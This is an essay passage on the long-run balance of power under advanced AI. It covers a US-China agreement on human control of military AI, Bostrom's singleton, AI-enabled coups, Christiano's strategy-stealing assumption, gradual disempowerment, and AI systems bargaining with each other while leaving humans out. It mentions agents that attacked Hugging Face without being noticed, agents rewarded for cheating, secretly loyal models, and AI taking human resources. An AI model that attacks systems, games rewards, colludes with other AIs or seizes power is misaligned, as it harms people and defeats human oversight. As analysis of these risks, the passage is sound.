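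On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent summarized the agreement as meaning that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

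The understanding addresses a real danger, since an automated system could start a war faster than anyone could stop it. But an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets would still be "involved", and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. The understanding also doesn't limit how powerful either country's AI may become. Bessent said after the meeting that America "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

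China responded cautiously. On 24 November it extended its pause on export restrictions for several minerals used in chips and military equipment, but kept other ways to retaliate. According to the Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the two presidents are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida.

At the start of December, the two governments had a broad understanding about military AI and a plan to warn each other about accidents, but they had published few details of either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel would also depend on companies noticing what their agents have done. A hotline to Beijing would not have helped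 in the week or so before OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because nobody in Washington would have known there was anything to report.

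## One dominant system or lasting competition in the long run

A warning channel between Washington and Beijing might help both governments get through their race, but it wouldn't determine who holds power once AI can do nearly all the work that people do now. One authority might hold power over all others, as in Bostrom's singleton, or several powers might keep competing for generations in a multipolar world. Nobody has seen either outcome, so arguments about them rely more on history and simple models than on experiments.

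### What a singleton could solve

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems. Overfishing is one example: crews can empty a sea that they all want to keep full, because any crew that holds back leaves more fish for its rivals. A singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even without a war, and divide the benefits of AI fairly before one state or company gets far enough ahead to keep them for itself. It could also change incentives worldwide. A country that taxes polluters may drive them abroad, but they can't escape a tax that applies everywhere.

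Lasting competition also means facing its risks every year. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that rival powers have a 0.5% chance each year of a war that destroys civilisation. The chance of such a war passes 10% after about 21 years and reaches 39% after a century. Any yearly risk that never falls will eventually become a near certainty, so a singleton that prevented these wars might be worth having even if it carried a considerable risk of its own.

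A singleton could form without conquest. Bostrom thinks governments might create one together, perhaps after a catastrophe, as they created the League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars. One could also arise if enough people adopted a moral code that told them to favour its other followers, since outsiders would then gain by joining.

### When the only authority goes wrong

Suppose any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny. Among 100 independent states of equal size, about ten would become tyrannies. If a singleton governed everyone instead, there would be a 10% chance that everyone lived under tyranny. The average number of victims is the same, but no other states could limit the damage done by a bad singleton. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control might let it suppress every internal challenge forever. According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, it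 might destroy civilisation when it came to power.

Honest mistakes could last too. A well-meaning world government might ban a useful medicine, and there would be no other country to show that it works. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies within it. This would help with honest mistakes but much less with tyranny, because the ruler could stop allowing those differences.

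### Coups with obedient machines

Tight control over AI could itself produce a bad singleton. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to keep the country running. A coup can fail if the soldiers or officials refuse. AI systems that could fight and govern would remove this obstacle.

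The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. If a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Developers could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and it could pass on that loyalty when it helped build its successors. Or a few people in a company or government could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

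In each case the AI does what its controllers want, so better control makes the coup easier unless the AI also refuses some of their orders. The report recommends training models to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several parties. It also advises governments not to centralise AI development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to end the race by merging the competitors, because a small group would want to capture the merged project.

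People who use AI to stage a coup might not stay in charge for long. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power, with few people left to keep it in check, and that misaligned systems could then easily take power from them. This seems right, and it gives even selfish plotters a reason to hesitate.

### Many powers and a gradual transition

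Bostrom also worries about worlds in which many AI systems share power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 but only 2 million by the early 1950s, because machines did their work more cheaply. Digital workers could similarly drive down human wages because their owners can copy them. If the hardware and electricity for a digital accountant cost €1 an hour, companies would keep adding copies until an hour of accounting sold for about €1, which is too little for a human accountant to live on.

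Unlike horses, people can own property, so people who own the machines could see their incomes rise enormously even as wages collapse, but those with only their labour to sell would depend on charity or the state. In Bostrom's bleakest scenario, competition removes everything that doesn't help digital minds produce, perhaps including consciousness, and leaves a rich economy with nobody to enjoy the wealth.

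The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic. In a debate with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008, he argued that a single project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world, because progress comes from many small improvements that people copy and trade, and a project that tried to invent everything alone would fall behind. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy of copied human minds that doubles every month or so, in which ordinary people no longer work but can live on investments they made earlier.

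Hanson expects law to protect those investments. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares people living among more capable machines to retirees choosing a country. Retirees mainly need their neighbours to respect their property, whether or not those neighbours share their values. The machines would have their own reason to respect people's property if they used the same laws to keep peace among themselves.

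AI's progress so far fits Hanson's gradual transition, but his argument about law is weaker. European settlers in North America enforced property rights among themselves while they took land from Indigenous peoples. Machines might likewise enforce laws among themselves that don't protect humans. Hanson's earlier work also supports the other side. Bostrom cites his model of a race to colonise space that uses up the resources everyone wanted.

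### Copying whatever gains influence

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives another reason people might keep their share. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the unaligned AI gets rich by building solar farms, an AI that serves people can build them too and give its owners the profits. More generally, the assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, an equally large group of humans has a strategy that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later.

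The argument builds on earlier work by Jessica Taylor. It treats humans as 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the groups and the AI should all end up with equal shares of influence, so humans keep 99%.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation for planning. He lists these ways in which it could fail:

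- Developers may learn to build capable AI without learning to align it. He thinks this is the most important.
- Later generations may have values that people today would reject.
- Companies and other institutions may pursue goals of their own, such as short-term targets.
- People are physically fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and systems that need to keep people alive can't copy that threat safely.
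- Manipulators may change what people want, which also changes what their AI tries to do.
- Some ideas may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits.
- A minority may win by blackmail, such as threatening to destroy the world unless it gets half.
- Reckless groups may profit from risks that careful ones refuse to take.
- AI systems with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to unite than people do.
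- People spend resources on enjoying life. If an AI with 1% invests everything and humans invest a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of all investment.
- Much of a civilisation's influence may come through simulations, though Christiano sees no clear reason why this would break the assumption.

In the comments on Christiano's essay, the writer Wei Dai argues that an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one with no owner to obey, and that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replies that owners needn't approve each step. They could ask the AI to get them money and keep it under their control, and let the AI work out how. This makes copying strategies much easier, but it requires an AI that its owner can trust with very broad orders.

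### How a small cost adds up

Safeguards that slow growth can also break the assumption. Suppose the systems that serve people wait for human approval and submit to audits. They start with 99% of all resources and double them every year. The remaining systems skip these precautions and multiply their resources by 2.2 every year.

The second group's resources therefore grow by a factor of 2.2/2 = 1.1 each year relative to the first group's. The groups are equal after *t* years, when

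1.1^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

The decline is easy to miss at first. The first group still has about 94% after 20 years and 85% after 30. Its share falls to half in year 48 and below 5% by year 80.

People wouldn't be poorer in absolute terms, because the first group's resources would have doubled 48 times. That much growth can't really happen, though, because if energy use grew as fast as resources, it would rise from today's roughly 20 trillion watts to more than the sun's entire output within 44 years. Growth would have to slow, and the shares might stop changing before they reached half. The outcome depends on how much growth happens while one group has the advantage.

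Governments could also change the result:

| Policy | When the first group's share falls to half |
|---|---|
| None | 48 years |
| Cheaper safeguards let the first group grow 110% a year | 99 years |
| A tax takes one-twelfth of the second group's yearly gains | 94 years |
| A tax takes one-sixth of those gains | Never |
| The one-sixth tax applies, but a tenth of the second group avoids it | 72 years |
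| Every system must use the same safeguards and grows 100% a year | Never |

The table assumes that nobody invests the tax revenue. If the government gave it to the first group, that group would do slightly better.

Evasion is the hardest part. The systems that avoid the tax start with 0.1% of all resources, but they overtake the first group in 72 years because nothing slows their growth. So a law has to cover almost everyone, or the authorities have to keep finding the evaders. The authorities have decades to do so, and people's systems hold most of the resources for much of that time. Christiano points out that a large majority can stop a minority instead of copying it.

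A tax or safety standard that applies to every AI system in the world would need some of the global coordination that Bostrom wants from a singleton. Several independent powers might achieve that coordination by treaty, as long as none of them sheltered evaders.

### Selection among AI systems

The faster group in the example gains ground because it grows faster, whether or not it wants power. Natural selection works the same way. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the usual conditions for natural selection because AI systems differ, new versions keep many features of old ones, and some kinds spread more than others. He expects companies to adopt systems that get results with little supervision, and he expects those systems to become better at spreading themselves and less likely to defer to people.

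In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that this looks more like domestication. Farmers decide which animals breed, and have made cattle much tamer than their wild ancestors. AI companies could select for obedience and harmlessness in the same way. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

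Domestication is the better comparison as long as people decide which systems to copy. But people can get traits they didn't choose, as OpenAI found when its training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. Companies may also select AI for profit, just as farmers breed cattle for milk and meat regardless of the effect on the cattle.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition between automated companies might end. Companies first automate their workers and then their managers. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, too quickly for regulators to follow. Directors are afraid to intervene because their company would lose its place in the market. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water, although nobody planned this. Critch calls it a process that doesn't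 depend on any particular agent, because if one company stopped, another would take over its role.

In the discussion of the essay, Christiano saw this mainly as a failure of alignment. An AI that really served a shareholder would warn her that her company was helping to destroy her drinking water. But a warning isn't always enough, because if she closes her company and its rivals carry on, she loses both her income and the water. She also needs a way to stop the rivals, such as a law that limits how much water any company may use.

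### When economies, cultures and states stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument from markets to the rest of society. It argues that institutions serve people reasonably well partly because those institutions need them. Americans have earned about 60% of national income through work for over a century, and their spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money because companies need their work, and that money gives companies a reason to serve them. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies will need people less and have less reason to serve them. In one simplified model, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so early pay rises wouldn't show that workers were safe.

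Governments also depend on people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. An automated police force would have no officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an idea that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. But AI systems could keep spreading an idea that no human community would survive. An early, mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became training data, and a few lines of text could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

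These changes can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising in its favour, as tobacco companies once did for cigarettes. Even the obvious remedy, in which the state taxes AI and gives everyone an income, makes people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them.

People can hand work to AI without losing power. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over society's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. Disempowered people might still be numerous and comfortable. Chin and colleagues cite work by Bales that likewise distinguishes AI that dominates people or deprives them of what they need from AI that merely plays the main role in deciding their future.

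According to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, people will probably hand over power to AI even if developers align each system with its user, and are then unlikely to survive for long.

### The replies

Davidson, who also worked on the coup report, doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between copies may push their pay down to the cost of computing, or governments could tax it at more than 50%. He therefore thinks it more likely that a few people would gain enormous power. He guesses that total disempowerment with technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

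He also asks how the leaders of a few states and companies could all lose control by accident when they would have truthful AI advisers, a strong interest in keeping their power and repeated chances to make agreements. Because the process is gradual, people could respond as they came to understand it, with AI's help.

This is a strong reply to the claim that all humans would lose power together, but it does little to reassure people who own no shares. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings today can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments might starve if the government seized them. Leaders might not protect people's long-term interests either, since some would accept a deal that kept them rich for life and left AI in charge afterwards.

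Formal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in how the government spends them. But British kings resisted losing their power, and Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him. People might similarly resist AI long before their own roles became only ceremonial.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for leaving out public resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People interpret new technology, organise against it and sometimes reverse a trend. They may also act on what they expect, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money and causes the failure. Fear of powerful AI might therefore cause a social upheaval before such AI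 exists.

He is right that a smooth loss of power is only one possibility. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, and a strike by workers nobody needs is unlikely to change much. People may also be slow to organise if AI divides them. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before independent agents, so many people may gain from AI while others lose.

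Voting could help people keep their influence after they lose their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a company-like legal form for AI agents, argues against the worry about disempowerment that humans will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its gains. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but fear they would matter less, as politicians came to rely on AI to write and interpret the laws.

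Who is right may depend on timing. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but can't vote their government out, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Its example is encouraging for countries that set up strong institutions before AI revenue arrives, though Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work.

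### Whether competition lasts

A world that starts with many competing powers may not stay that way. If AI speeds up its own improvement, a small lead can become decisive. When capability doubles every year, a developer that is six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability starts doubling every month, the same six-month lead makes the developer 64 times as capable. Hanson replies that a lead rarely stays intact, because rivals copy ideas and buy what they can't invent. His reply would be weaker if the leader kept its methods secret or improved faster than rivals could copy them.

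Competing AI systems could also merge. Suppose two equally strong systems could fight for control of everything, but the war would destroy a fifth of it. Each would expect to end up with half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. If they agreed to share control equally instead, each would get 50%. Governments often fail to reach such bargains because they don't trust each other, but AI systems that could inspect each other's code might find trust easier. If they agreed to act together from then on, they would become one dominant system even though neither had defeated the other.

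Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that some kind of singleton will eventually form. He points to the growth of human societies from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international organisations. That trend gives his view some support, but many empires have also broken up, and he notes that cryptography might make central control harder.

An agreement between AI systems needn't include people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models mathematically when an AI that doesn't care about people would still leave them enough. In the model, institutions can protect the share people need only while that share is smaller than what the AI would lose by taking it, counting both the loss of their cooperation and the damage from a conflict. Suppose people need 8% of all resources. If the AI would lose 10% without their cooperation and another 5% in a conflict,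 it does better to let them keep their 8%. Once it can replace nearly all their work, so that it would lose only 1% without their cooperation, its total loss falls to 6% and it gains by taking what they have.

With very fast growth, supporting people might take so little of the available resources that this hardly matters. According to the same paper, that holds only if the AI's goals can be satisfied, since an AI that always wants more will want the 8% too. People's usefulness to AI will probably fall whatever they do, so their safety would depend on whether AI cares about them and how much it would lose in a conflict. Competing systems could increase that loss if some of the strong ones stayed on people's side and refused to join the agreement.
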